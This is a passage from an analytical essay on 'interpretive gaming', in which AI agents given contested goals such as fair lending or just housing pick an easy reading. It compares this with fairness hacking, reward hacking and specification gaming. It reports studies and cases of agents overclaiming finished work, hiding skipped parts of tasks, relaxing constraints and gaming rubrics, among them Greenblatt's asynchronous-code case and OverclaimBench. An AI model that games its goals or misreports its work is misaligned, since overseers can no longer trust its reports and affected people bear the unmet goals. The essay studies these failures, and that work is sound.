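Suppose the lender tells an AI agent to "lend fairly" and judges it by profit. Race blindness is the cheapest definition of fairness, costing 0.7% of the maximum profit, compared with 7.2% for equal opportunity and 30.2% for demographic parity. An agent that minimizes this cost will apply the same cut-off to everyone and report that lending is now fair.

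Neither race blindness nor equal opportunity is logically weaker than the other. A lender that achieves equal opportunity by setting a separate cut-off for each race fails race blindness. A lender that uses a single cut-off fails equal opportunity in these data, because Black people who would not default are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. The only pair in the table where one criterion is logically weaker is equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equalized odds adds a further requirement to equal opportunity, so equal opportunity can't cost the lender more. It costs much less because equalized odds forces the lender to judge every group as inaccurately as the group whose defaults the score predicts worst.

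The three statistical definitions rank differently again by how easy they are to check. Demographic parity depends only on the decisions, while equalized odds also depends on the true outcomes, as Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*. A lender normally cannot observe whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Demographic parity, the most expensive of the three to meet, is therefore the easiest to check from outside. It may also be the easiest to fake. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), which studies companies that adjust their systems' answers to pass a fairness audit, calls it the easiest measure to manipulate for the same reason.

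The profit figures also show how large a change in costs would reveal why the agent chose race blindness. If the lender charged the agent 7% of maximum profit for using a single cut-off, race blindness would keep 92.3% of that maximum and equal opportunity 92.8%. An agent that had chosen race blindness because it cost less would switch to equal opportunity, while one that thinks it wrong to look at an applicant's race would pay the charge.

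In all these numbers, cost means lost profit. An agent that minimized its own effort instead could refuse every applicant. Refusing everyone takes one line of code and passes all four tests, because every race then has the same cut-off and the same approval rate of zero. Philosophers call this problem leveling down, which Weerts and colleagues describe as achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Here, refusing everyone would not be an admissible reading, because the instruction was to lend.

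Race blindness itself is clearly admissible. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but people dispute whether it also covers disparate impact, where a neutral rule falls harder on one group. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that it does not (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect in July, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warned that courts might disagree. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the rule abandons a standard that regulators first published in 1977 and that Congress and the courts have consistently supported.

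An American lender's agent would also have a legal reason, unrelated to saving money, to avoid separate cut-offs for each race, since they treat applicants differently because of race. The lender could still do more than ignore race, though. Hardt and colleagues note that it can invest in better data, which costs more than changing a cut-off but would help it recognize creditworthy people whom the present score misses. They also warn that meeting their own definitions does not prove fairness, so an agent that reported only that lending is now fair would overstate what it had shown under any of them.

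The most expensive definition is not automatically the best either. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses evidence that demographic parity can hurt the group it is supposed to help, because more of its members receive loans they cannot afford and then default. To give a principled reason for preferring one measure, Buijsman draws on Rawls and proposes starting with the most vulnerable group and choosing the measure that matters most to it. Someone can reject that reason, but it does not depend on which measure the lender finds cheapest.

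### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges in Broward County, Florida, saw its scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, used the same data to argue that it was not.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* grouped defendants by whether they reoffended within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe instead grouped defendants by their scores. Among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a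 given rating meant roughly the same thing for both races.

Simple arithmetic explains how both could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *h* the share of its reoffenders whom the program flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. Flagged reoffenders then make up *p* × *h* of the group, and people flagged by mistake make up *p* × *h* × (1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives

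false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *h*.

ProPublica measured reoffending by new arrests, and in its data 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The term *p*/(1 − *p*) was therefore 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if *v* and *h* had been the same for both groups, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have been about 1.6 times as likely to get a higher-risk score. The actual ratio was 1.9, partly because the program also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. When groups reoffend at different rates, no program can make all three rates equal unless its predictions are perfect.

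In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton argues that Northpointe's choice of measure was convenient. She observes that it produced small racial differences where ProPublica's produced large ones, and that Northpointe called its own statistics the "correct" ones while it had a product to defend. ProPublica also had an interest, since finding bias makes a better story than finding none, but its published method included the 63% and 59% figures that favored Northpointe.

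This evidence does not establish that Northpointe was gaming. Its conception of fairness was admissible, and although the company had a motive to prefer that conception, nobody knows which measure it would have defended if the results had been reversed. Northpointe also named its measure in the title of its reply, which included the phrase "Predictive Parity". An informed reader could tell from this which sense of fairness the company meant, but not that a rival sense was equally respectable.

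### Fairness hacking and discrimination hacking

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness call choosing the measure to suit the verdict "fairness hacking". Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, took the term from p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. They distinguish two forms. In intra-metric fairness hacking, someone keeps one measure of fairness and varies which attributes, such as age or sex, they test or report. Inter-metric fairness hacking means trying different measures on the same attribute and reporting only the one that gives the desired answer.

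One study tested a program that predicted how much medical care patients would use. Of 12 fairness measures, 4 indicated a bias against white people and 8 a bias against Black people. An engineer who wanted either conclusion could have found a published measure to support it. On one measure, equal opportunity, the racial gap was 12.1 percentage points. That gap was statistically significant if race was the only attribute tested, but not after a correction for testing all 134 attributes in the data.

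Such corrections work against intra-metric hacking because the extra findings are flukes, but not against inter-metric hacking, where the differences between measures are real. Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers choose and justify a measure before they see the results, and explain why they dismissed any others. They mention COMPAS as perhaps the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that nobody can say either side did it intentionally.

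Inter-metric fairness hacking is the closest human precedent for interpretive gaming. The main difference is timing: a fairness hacker looks for a measure that an existing program already passes, while the housing agent chose a conception first and then changed the rulebook to meet it. An agent could easily do both by searching the tests of justice for one that the current rules nearly pass, then making the few edits needed to pass it.

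Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking*, describe a different kind of selection called discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, in which a company chooses a model because it looks fair on one sample, whether deliberately or by accident. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, splitting the data into training and test sets in ten different ways. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of about 20% between men's and women's approval rates. On one of the ten splits, its gap was only 6.74%, which made it look like the fairest of the four. A company that reported only that split would be making a claim that is false by the company's own measure of fairness. Interpretive gaming is harder to refute, because the agent has met the conception it chose.

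AI agents can produce both kinds of misleading result when asked to. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), four leading agents analyzed simulated data that contained no effect. When asked for a compelling finding, they reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. One agent's estimates hardly changed, with the share clearly below zero rising from 18.7% to 26.0%, but its verdict on the hypothesis flipped. It had kept most of the analysis the same and changed what it counted as support. An agent with a contested goal could likewise change what it counts as success when claiming to have met that goal. In both experiments, though, the agents were asked for a favorable answer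 and were not looking for an easy one on their own initiative.

### Four lending agents

Imagine four agents that each receive the instruction to lend fairly, and that each end up applying a single credit score cut-off to everyone.

An agent may apply a single cut-off to all loan applicants because it sincerely believes that fairness means ignoring race. If it would keep the cut-off even at greater expense, it is not gaming the goal. This holds even if it reports only that lending is now fair, though that would be a poor report. An agent that knows other people define fair lending differently should say which definition it used, however sure it is of its own.

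Sincerity is a limited safeguard because beliefs about fairness can follow self-interest. Rustichini and Villeval (2014) asked people what was fair in several games before and after they played for real money. In some of the games, players who had behaved more selfishly later adjusted their judgments to fit what they had done, possibly deceiving themselves. An agent could likewise come to believe in a conception because it was convenient, and keep believing in it after it stops being convenient. Whether to call that gaming depends on whether one considers how the belief formed. Under the definition above, the agent is not gaming now, but the process that formed its belief may have favored conceptions that were easy to meet.

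Another agent mistakenly thinks that "fair lending" has a single settled legal meaning, which is race blindness. If it would have made the same mistake however hard race blindness was to achieve, it is not gaming, and a correction should fix the problem. But suppose it looked through possible meanings one at a time and stopped at the first that seemed manageable. If race blindness had been difficult, it would have kept looking and found the others. This agent never compared two conceptions or intended to mislead anyone, but its choice still depended on difficulty. It meets all three conditions. Counting this as gaming seems right, because the lender faces the same unpredictability as with an agent that deliberately weighed the difficulty of each conception.

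A third agent thinks that equal opportunity is the right conception but lacks the data on race and repayment to pursue it, so it applies the single cut-off as the best available step. Because it would have acted differently with the data, it may seem to have chosen a narrow conception for being easier to meet. But what matters is the conception by which an agent judges the job complete, and applying the cut-off does not change that. The agent is honest about its partial work if it reports that it has removed race from the decision and could not go further. If it reports that lending is fair, it is gaming, because it has silently replaced the conception it believes in with one it had the data to meet.

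The last agent picks race blindness because it takes little work, and it tells the lender this. It also says that every applicant now faces the same cut-off, and that Black applicants who would repay are still less likely than white ones to qualify. This agent is not gaming, because the lender knows enough to ask for a different version, even if it may be annoyed to get the one that took the least work. A phrase like "fair under standard criteria" would not have been enough, because the lender could not tell from it which criteria the agent meant or who still loses out.

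## How interpretive gaming differs from reward hacking

AI research may already have a name for what the housing agent did. The most likely candidates are specification gaming, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. The standard examples of all three come from games and simulations, where everyone knew what the system was supposed to do.

### The boat race

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the goal of the game, "as understood by most humans", as finishing quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game itself awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it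 could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the boat race as an example, because circling the lagoon earned the stated reward without winning the race. In another example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it.

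Some unexpected solutions are good ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped block on one spectrum, and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. People can still tell these two apart because they know the designers wanted a stacked block and a won game.

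### Reward hacking with two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the system learns from. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Write *R*(*a*) for the true reward that policy *a* can expect, and *P*(*a*) for its proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies *a* and *b* with

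*P*(*a*) > *P*(*b*) and *R*(*a*) < *R*(*b*).

Suppose a homeowner wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values the three rooms equally, but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning just the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The robot could therefore increase its proxy reward by switching from the second policy to the first, even though the homeowner prefers the second.

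An incomplete reward is sometimes harmless. If a homeowner rewards a cleaning robot for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, no choice of rooms can raise the robot's reward (the proxy) while lowering the homeowner's true reward. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can include random choices, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. They infer that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable if the true reward is a broad set of human values. Hackable here means only that hacking is possible, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds it too restrictive, and argues that a good definition would count a system as hacking only when its true reward falls below a certain threshold.

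The inequalities are symmetric, so they do not determine which reward is the true one. Suppose the housing office could use either of two rulebooks, one with the extra points for disabled applicants and one without any group rules. A councillor who believes in formal equality ranks the second rulebook higher, and a councillor who puts need first ranks the first one higher. Their two conceptions of justice are therefore hackable with respect to each other. If need is the true standard, the housing agent exploited a proxy, but if formal equality is, an agent that kept the points would have done so. Someone therefore has to decide which conception the agent should have served.

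### Goal misgeneralization

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training it shared its simulated world with an expert that always knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then swapped the expert for a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent kept following, steering skillfully around obstacles even as it lost more and more reward. Its behavior in training had fitted two goals, visiting the spheres in order and following its partner, and the test showed that it had learned the second. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" in the same way, for an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the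 end of the level.

Suppose an agent saw in training only rulebooks whose group rules resembled the clause against unmarried couples, so that deleting them was right on any conception of justice. It might then also delete the points for disabled applicants, no matter how much work that took. This would not be interpretive gaming, because the agent's reading does not depend on how much work it takes. Calling it misgeneralization would also mean claiming that the intended goal was to keep the points.

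### Current usage

Researchers now use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats them as the same thing. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner count an action as a hack if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. They note that some people reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring system.

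*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes separate names for two behaviors that the term covers. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behavior that the developers would have preferred not to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given to it in words. The two often occur together, but a model can learn to cheat on tasks without any faulty reward, for instance from training on documents about reward hacking. The housing agent's behavior is closer to task gaming, because it can be identified from the instruction and the result, without knowing how the agent was trained. But task gaming also involves failing to do what the user intended, and the housing office's intention may not have been definite enough to judge that.

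### The argument for a difference

The case for treating interpretive gaming as a separate behavior has four steps:

1. To call something a hack is to assume an intended outcome that the behavior misses.
2. For a contested goal, no agreed outcome exists.
3. The result alone therefore cannot show that the agent hacked the goal.
4. If the agent is at fault, the fault lies in how it chose its reading and how it reported the result.

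Each step needs some qualification.

People can recognize a hack without knowing exactly what the designer intended, as long as they know enough to rule out what the system did. OpenAI wanted the boat to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the others. Two people could disagree about whether a fast second place is better than a slow win and still agree that circling a lagoon achieves neither. So the argument requires people to disagree about whether the particular result is just, not only about justice in general. In the housing case they do, because some council members would accept the new rulebook.

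One could also judge the result by whether it is just, regardless of what anyone intended. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, show that researchers use "alignment" for several different ideals, including matching the developers' intentions and meeting an external moral standard. Neuman points out that a system that learns to maximize the approval of human raters is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice, since a popular policy can still be discriminatory. By an external standard, the housing agent might have failed even if every councillor was pleased.

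If justice has one correct conception, the new rulebook could well be unjust. But a critic who says so has to defend a conception of justice against people who hold another one, while OpenAI could fault the boat's behavior without settling a dispute of that kind. Even if the critic is right, an unjust rulebook does not prove that the agent gamed its goal, because the agent may have sincerely followed a mistaken conception of justice.

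### When the principal's intention settles the matter

The head of the housing office may have had a definite conception in mind without writing it down. If so, the agent either met it or missed it, and the head can say which. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes finding out what people want from deciding what the target should be. An agent working for this head only has to find out what the head wants. If it settles for a narrow reading because that reading is easier to meet, and the head meant something else, it has gamed its specification in the ordinary sense. Interpretive gaming is therefore distinct only if the instruction contains a contested word and the principal has left the conception open.

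A principal can leave a goal's meaning open by being undecided. The head may never have thought about disabled applicants, but might still say "that isn't what I meant" on seeing the new list, and this could be true. If the head would have rejected the change had anyone described it beforehand, the agent did miss something. But if the head had no view until a complaint arrived, the head formed an intention only then, and the agent could not have failed to meet it earlier.

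Sometimes the principal is many people. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "equality under the law" lets people who disagree deeply adopt a constitution. An earlier article of his, quoted in the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), gives the example of people who favor racial equality but are divided over affirmative action. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adds that ambiguous drafting can help a law pass, because each legislator can read their preferred meaning into it.

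Suppose that nine councillors vote for a "just" allocation, five thinking of need and four of formal equality. The council voted only on the word, so the majority's reading is not necessarily what the council intended. If the five had proposed a rule about need, some of the five might have objected to the details, and the motion might have failed.

He and colleagues also tested how much language models agree about such words. Five models judged whether chatbot responses complied with each of 56 rules, adapted from principles the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. One rule required responses to recognize a right to universal equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. In more than 85% of the scenarios, at least one model disagreed with the others.

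This is only indirect evidence about contested goals. The judges were models, and one dissenter out of five counted as disagreement. The scenarios came from ordinary conversations, so some of the models may have differed over whether a rule about equality applied at all. A rule about wanting only humanity's benefit divided the models about as often. Disagreement usually fell when the researchers told all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. A principal could likewise narrow the range of readings by giving a method, without choosing a conception.

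Finally, a principal can have firm views without making them the standard for judging whether the agent succeeded. The parent in Dworkin's example has a conception of fairness but gives it no special standing. If the head of the housing office gave the instruction in the same way, the agent would not fail simply by disagreeing with the head.

### What a result can show

Some results are failures on any reading. No informed person thinks that ranking housing applicants by surname is just, or that a lender told to lend fairly can comply by refusing everyone. As He and colleagues explain, the absurdity doctrine lets American courts disregard or modify a provision if applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. So the claim that a result alone cannot show a hack holds only when the result satisfies an admissible conception. Interpretive gaming requires such a conception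 anyway, so this limit barely weakens the argument. But it means an agent cannot excuse every result by pointing out that the word is contested.

The result can also fall short of the conception the agent itself chose. If the housing agent had overlooked the preference for veterans, the new rulebook would fail formal equality, and the agent's claim to have finished the task would be false by its own standard. That would be overclaiming, which anyone could show by reading the rulebook.

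Reward hacking can be hard to identify from a single conversation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a setting in which a model handles customer service for a startup, with some simulated customers friendly and others hostile. The model has to share a link at the end of each conversation so that the customer can rate it. A model that leaves out the link once may have forgotten it, so the researchers measured hacking by how much more often the model left it out for hostile customers than for friendly ones. In another of their settings, one conversation is enough to identify hacking. The model has a sales quota that it cannot reach with valid sales, so if it reaches the quota, it must have logged an invalid one, such as a colleague's.

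An observer can't tell from a single job why the housing agent or the customer service model acted as it did. The observer would have to compare jobs in which different readings take little effort to satisfy. But unlike the housing agent, the customer service model breaks an instruction that nobody disputes.

### Who is at fault

A wheelchair user who now waits longer for a ground-floor flat has a complaint about the result, and may not care how the agent chose its reading of the goal. The four-step argument does not weaken that complaint, but the complaint alone is not enough to show that the agent gamed the goal.

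The office may deserve some of the blame for giving an instruction with no test in it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. For the Lego task, they suggest a reward that also requires the red block to be right side up, with its bottom face lined up with the top of the blue block. The office could specify its task more fully too, but only by committing to one conception, which a divided council may be unable to do. If so, the office depends more on the agent to choose a reading for good reasons and to say which one it chose.

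### Whether all specification gaming exploits a reading

A skeptic can reply that every case of specification gaming satisfies some reading of the goal. The boat, for example, did very well if doing well means scoring points. The objection is stronger for language-model agents, because they receive their goals in words. A model that logs a colleague's deal has, on some reading, recorded a sale. The housing agent may also have exploited a loophole, just one that is easier to defend.

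Interpretive gaming differs from reward hacking in that people defend the narrow reading. Judges and voters defend formal equality as a conception of justice, including many who would be worse off if it were put into practice, but nobody defends circling a lagoon as a way to win a boat race. Krakovna and colleagues do say that exploiting a loophole can be a good sign for researchers who are testing a learning algorithm, but they are praising the algorithm and do not suggest that the boat raced well.

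Some cases will fall between interpretive gaming and reward hacking, because a reading can have more or fewer informed defenders. Suppose an office tells an agent to make its waiting list fair, and the agent removes every household that failed to answer one letter. Some housing managers would defend this as fair to the applicants who keep their details up to date, while others would call it a trick for shortening the list. One could reasonably say either that the agent exploited a loophole or that it adopted a narrow conception of fairness, depending on how seriously one takes the managers who defend it.

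### When a rubric rewards the narrow reading

The two behaviors can also occur together. To train language models on tasks without a single correct answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Another model grades each response, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under this scheme a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss with easier ones.

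For example, suppose a developer trains an agent to revise housing rules with this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| No rule names a social group | 3 |
| The report explains every change | 2 |
| The new rules are in plain language | 1 |
| Disabled households wait no longer than others for a suitable flat | 4 |

An agent that meets the three easy criteria scores 6/10, while one that spends all its effort on disabled households and meets only that criterion scores 4/10. If the developer thinks the disabled-households criterion matters more than the other three together, the rubric ranks these two agents in the wrong order, which makes it hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. An agent that adopts formal equality because it scores well is then hacking the developer's rubric. If it also tells a housing office that the allocation is now just, without saying that it read "just" as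 formal equality, it is also engaging in interpretive gaming.

One option that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* discusses is for the developer to give credit for a group of criteria only when a response meets all of them. But to choose the criteria for the group, the developer would have to decide what justice requires.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in medicine. They used rubrics and an accurate grader to train a small language model to answer medical questions. Judges who applied the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. This may be because about 90% of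 the weight in the rubrics rewarded responses for including something, but the evidence for that explanation is only correlational.

Graders can also reward a narrow reading by misapplying a broad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. A grader that made this mistake with "abolish slavery and secure the vote" would give full credit for abolition alone.

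*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this kind of hacking partly by the gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger "gold" judge, but cautions that even the gold judge is not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues say the same of their panel. In medicine, a stronger judge can at least be better at spotting false statements. A gold judge of just housing would need a conception of justice, so part of the gap would reflect a disagreement between the two judges about what justice is. Comparing judges works properly only if the developer has already chosen a conception of justice.

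Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. With a weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked during training. A developer can use this measure to detect when a model has stopped learning to meet the rubric, but not to determine whether the rubric contains the right conception of justice.

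If the developer wrote the rubric because they sincerely believe in formal equality, an agent that follows it is not reward hacking. The housing office, which never saw the rubric, could still object that the agent chose its reading to score well and didn't say so. The same edits would then be faithful to the developer's intent but count as interpretive gaming toward the office.

| Behavior | What the system misses | Who could object | Evidence that would show it |
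|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The outcome that the designer or user intended | Anyone who knows what the task was for | Usually the result itself, such as a boat that never finishes the race |
| Reward hacking | The true reward, while the proxy reward rises | Whoever can say what the true reward is | A proxy score that rises while an independent measure of the true reward falls |
| Goal misgeneralization | The intended goal, in situations unlike those in training | Anyone who knows the intended goal | Skilled pursuit of a different goal, after training with a correct reward |
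| Hacking a rubric for a contested goal | What the author of the rubric wanted it to measure | The author, and also the user if the agent hides its reading | A reading that changes with the rubric's weights, and the author's own account of what matters most |
| Interpretive gaming | Nothing in the conception it adopted, though it may leave rival conceptions unmet | People with a rival conception can object to the result, and the principal can object to the choice and the silence | A reading that changes when the costs change, and a report that does not name the reading |

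## Why an agent would settle for the narrow reading

The sample rubric for housing rules gave an agent one reason to adopt formal equality, because the agent could earn six points out of ten without helping any disabled household. More generally, training may reward an agent for work that looks finished. An agent might also settle for a narrow reading because it faces no penalty for claiming to be done, judges its own work badly, avoids taking political sides, or lacks the means to do more. Several of these causes can apply to one agent, but they would lead to different behavior, and in some cases the choice would not count as interpretive gaming. Most of the evidence comes from coding, file review and scientific research, so it bears only indirectly on contested political goals.

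### Training that rewards looking finished

Suppose a model makes two separate attempts at revising the same rulebook during reinforcement learning. In one, it deletes every rule that names a group and reports that the allocation is now just. In the other, it collects data on need, adjusts the points several times, and reports that refugees still wait longer than other households. A grader that reads only the reports may well score the confident one higher. If so, training will make narrow readings more common, even if the people who built the grader didn't want that.

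An agent trained this way should favor readings that it can easily show it has met, which are not always the cheapest to meet. Suppose a grader sees only each applicant's race and whether the lender approved them. Of the four definitions of fair lending, this grader can confirm only demographic parity. An agent trying to look finished would therefore choose demographic parity, even though the lending figures show it is the most expensive of the four, while an agent trying only to protect profit would choose race blindness, the cheapest.

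In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described what he called apparent-success-seeking, a model's tendency to try to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He was writing mainly about his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found them most likely to skip part of a task when it was tricky and it wasn't immediately clear whether it had been done, and then to present the task as done.

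In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on something else while it waits for a slow step. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model presented the old versions as a feature that preserved backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

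Greenblatt also found that on hard tasks with fuzzy constraints, the models very often relaxed the constraints and did not always mention it. This comes close to choosing a narrow reading, but he adds that the relaxed task typically had no value, and fairly obviously so. Informed people would therefore not have defended it as a reading of his request.

He put the chance at about 70% that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks that stretched the models available by then as much as his tasks had stretched Opus. But he thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, including those on which human experts often disagree. Pursuing a contested political goal is a task of this kind.

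This is one heavy user's experience, and he warns that his way of working makes such failures more common and more visible. He suspects, but has not tested, that they come from poor incentives in training on hard-to-check tasks. Some of the early stopping may have a simpler cause. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and it may have learned that reaching the limit was risky.

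Newer models cheat less, at least on tasks where people can identify cheating. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios to test how often they exploit flaws in a task's scoring. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time, while several other developers' models did so at least 10% of the time. This fits the optimistic part of Greenblatt's forecast. It is little evidence about the pessimistic part, because such a benchmark needs tasks on which people can recognize a cheat.

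Seeking a grader's approval can also make an agent do too much. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, and that mission creep is common as a result. If graders liked long lists of reforms, the housing agent might adopt a sweeping conception of justice that nobody at the office wanted. Rewarding apparent success should therefore produce narrow readings only where graders cannot see what those readings leave out, or do not care.

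What the grader could see seemed to affect the work of 936 AI agents doing machine learning research, in a study described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. Humans chose broad themes, and each agent typically chose its own hypothesis and methods. When evaluation relied only on the text of the papers, agents often overstated null findings and pursued narrow variations of existing benchmarks. Running the code and data caught flaws that text-only review had missed. But the agents may have preferred small variations because small experiments take fewer resources to run.

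### Claims that cost nothing

As a task gets longer or more tedious, doing it takes an agent more effort, but claiming to have done it does not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) offers this as a possible explanation of overclaiming, which means reporting work or a degree of completion that the agent's own record contradicts.

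OverclaimBench measures overclaiming with five file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security problems and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The jobs were feasible, since all the files fitted within every model's context window. The prompt also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so it could always give an honest account of a partial one. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers used a lenient test of coverage, counting a file as covered if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file.

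Even so, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted this in 152 of those runs, claimed a complete review in 409, and didn't mention the gap in 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file.

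Several results fit the idea that the effort required by the work matters. Agents did not reliably overclaim when the sets of files were simpler. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, as one would expect if making the claim takes the same effort either way. In another experiment, with six models, the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents. Complete reviews became more common, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this at least 83% of the time, whichever model it used.

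Agents may make false claims because doing so takes little effort or because faulty training rewards encouraged it. Both explanations can be true, because a false claim remains an easy option only if nobody penalizes it. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The exact rates should not be applied to agents' work in general, because the researchers designed the jobs to demand unusually thorough reading.

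Unlike justice, file review also has a fact of the matter. A log records whether any line of a file reached the agent, and people who disagree about what makes a good review can all read it. No log could settle whether the housing allocation is just. OverclaimBench counts false reports of work, and the housing agent made none, since its list of edits was accurate.

The closest parallel to the housing agent's report is a partial review that does not mention the gap. The reader assumes that "review" has its usual meaning, as the housing office may with "just". Models differed sharply. Grok-4.6 neither disclosed the gap nor claimed completeness in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews, and it explicitly claimed completeness in 8. Claude Opus 5 always did one or the other, but it claimed completeness in 36 of 61. Checking only for false statements would miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports.

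Misleading reports are common in ordinary work too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had given to developers in real conversations. They found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. They also examined 339 unfaithful claims from conversations in which the agent admitted or corrected the problem after a user challenged it. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded, though this set includes only problems that users noticed.

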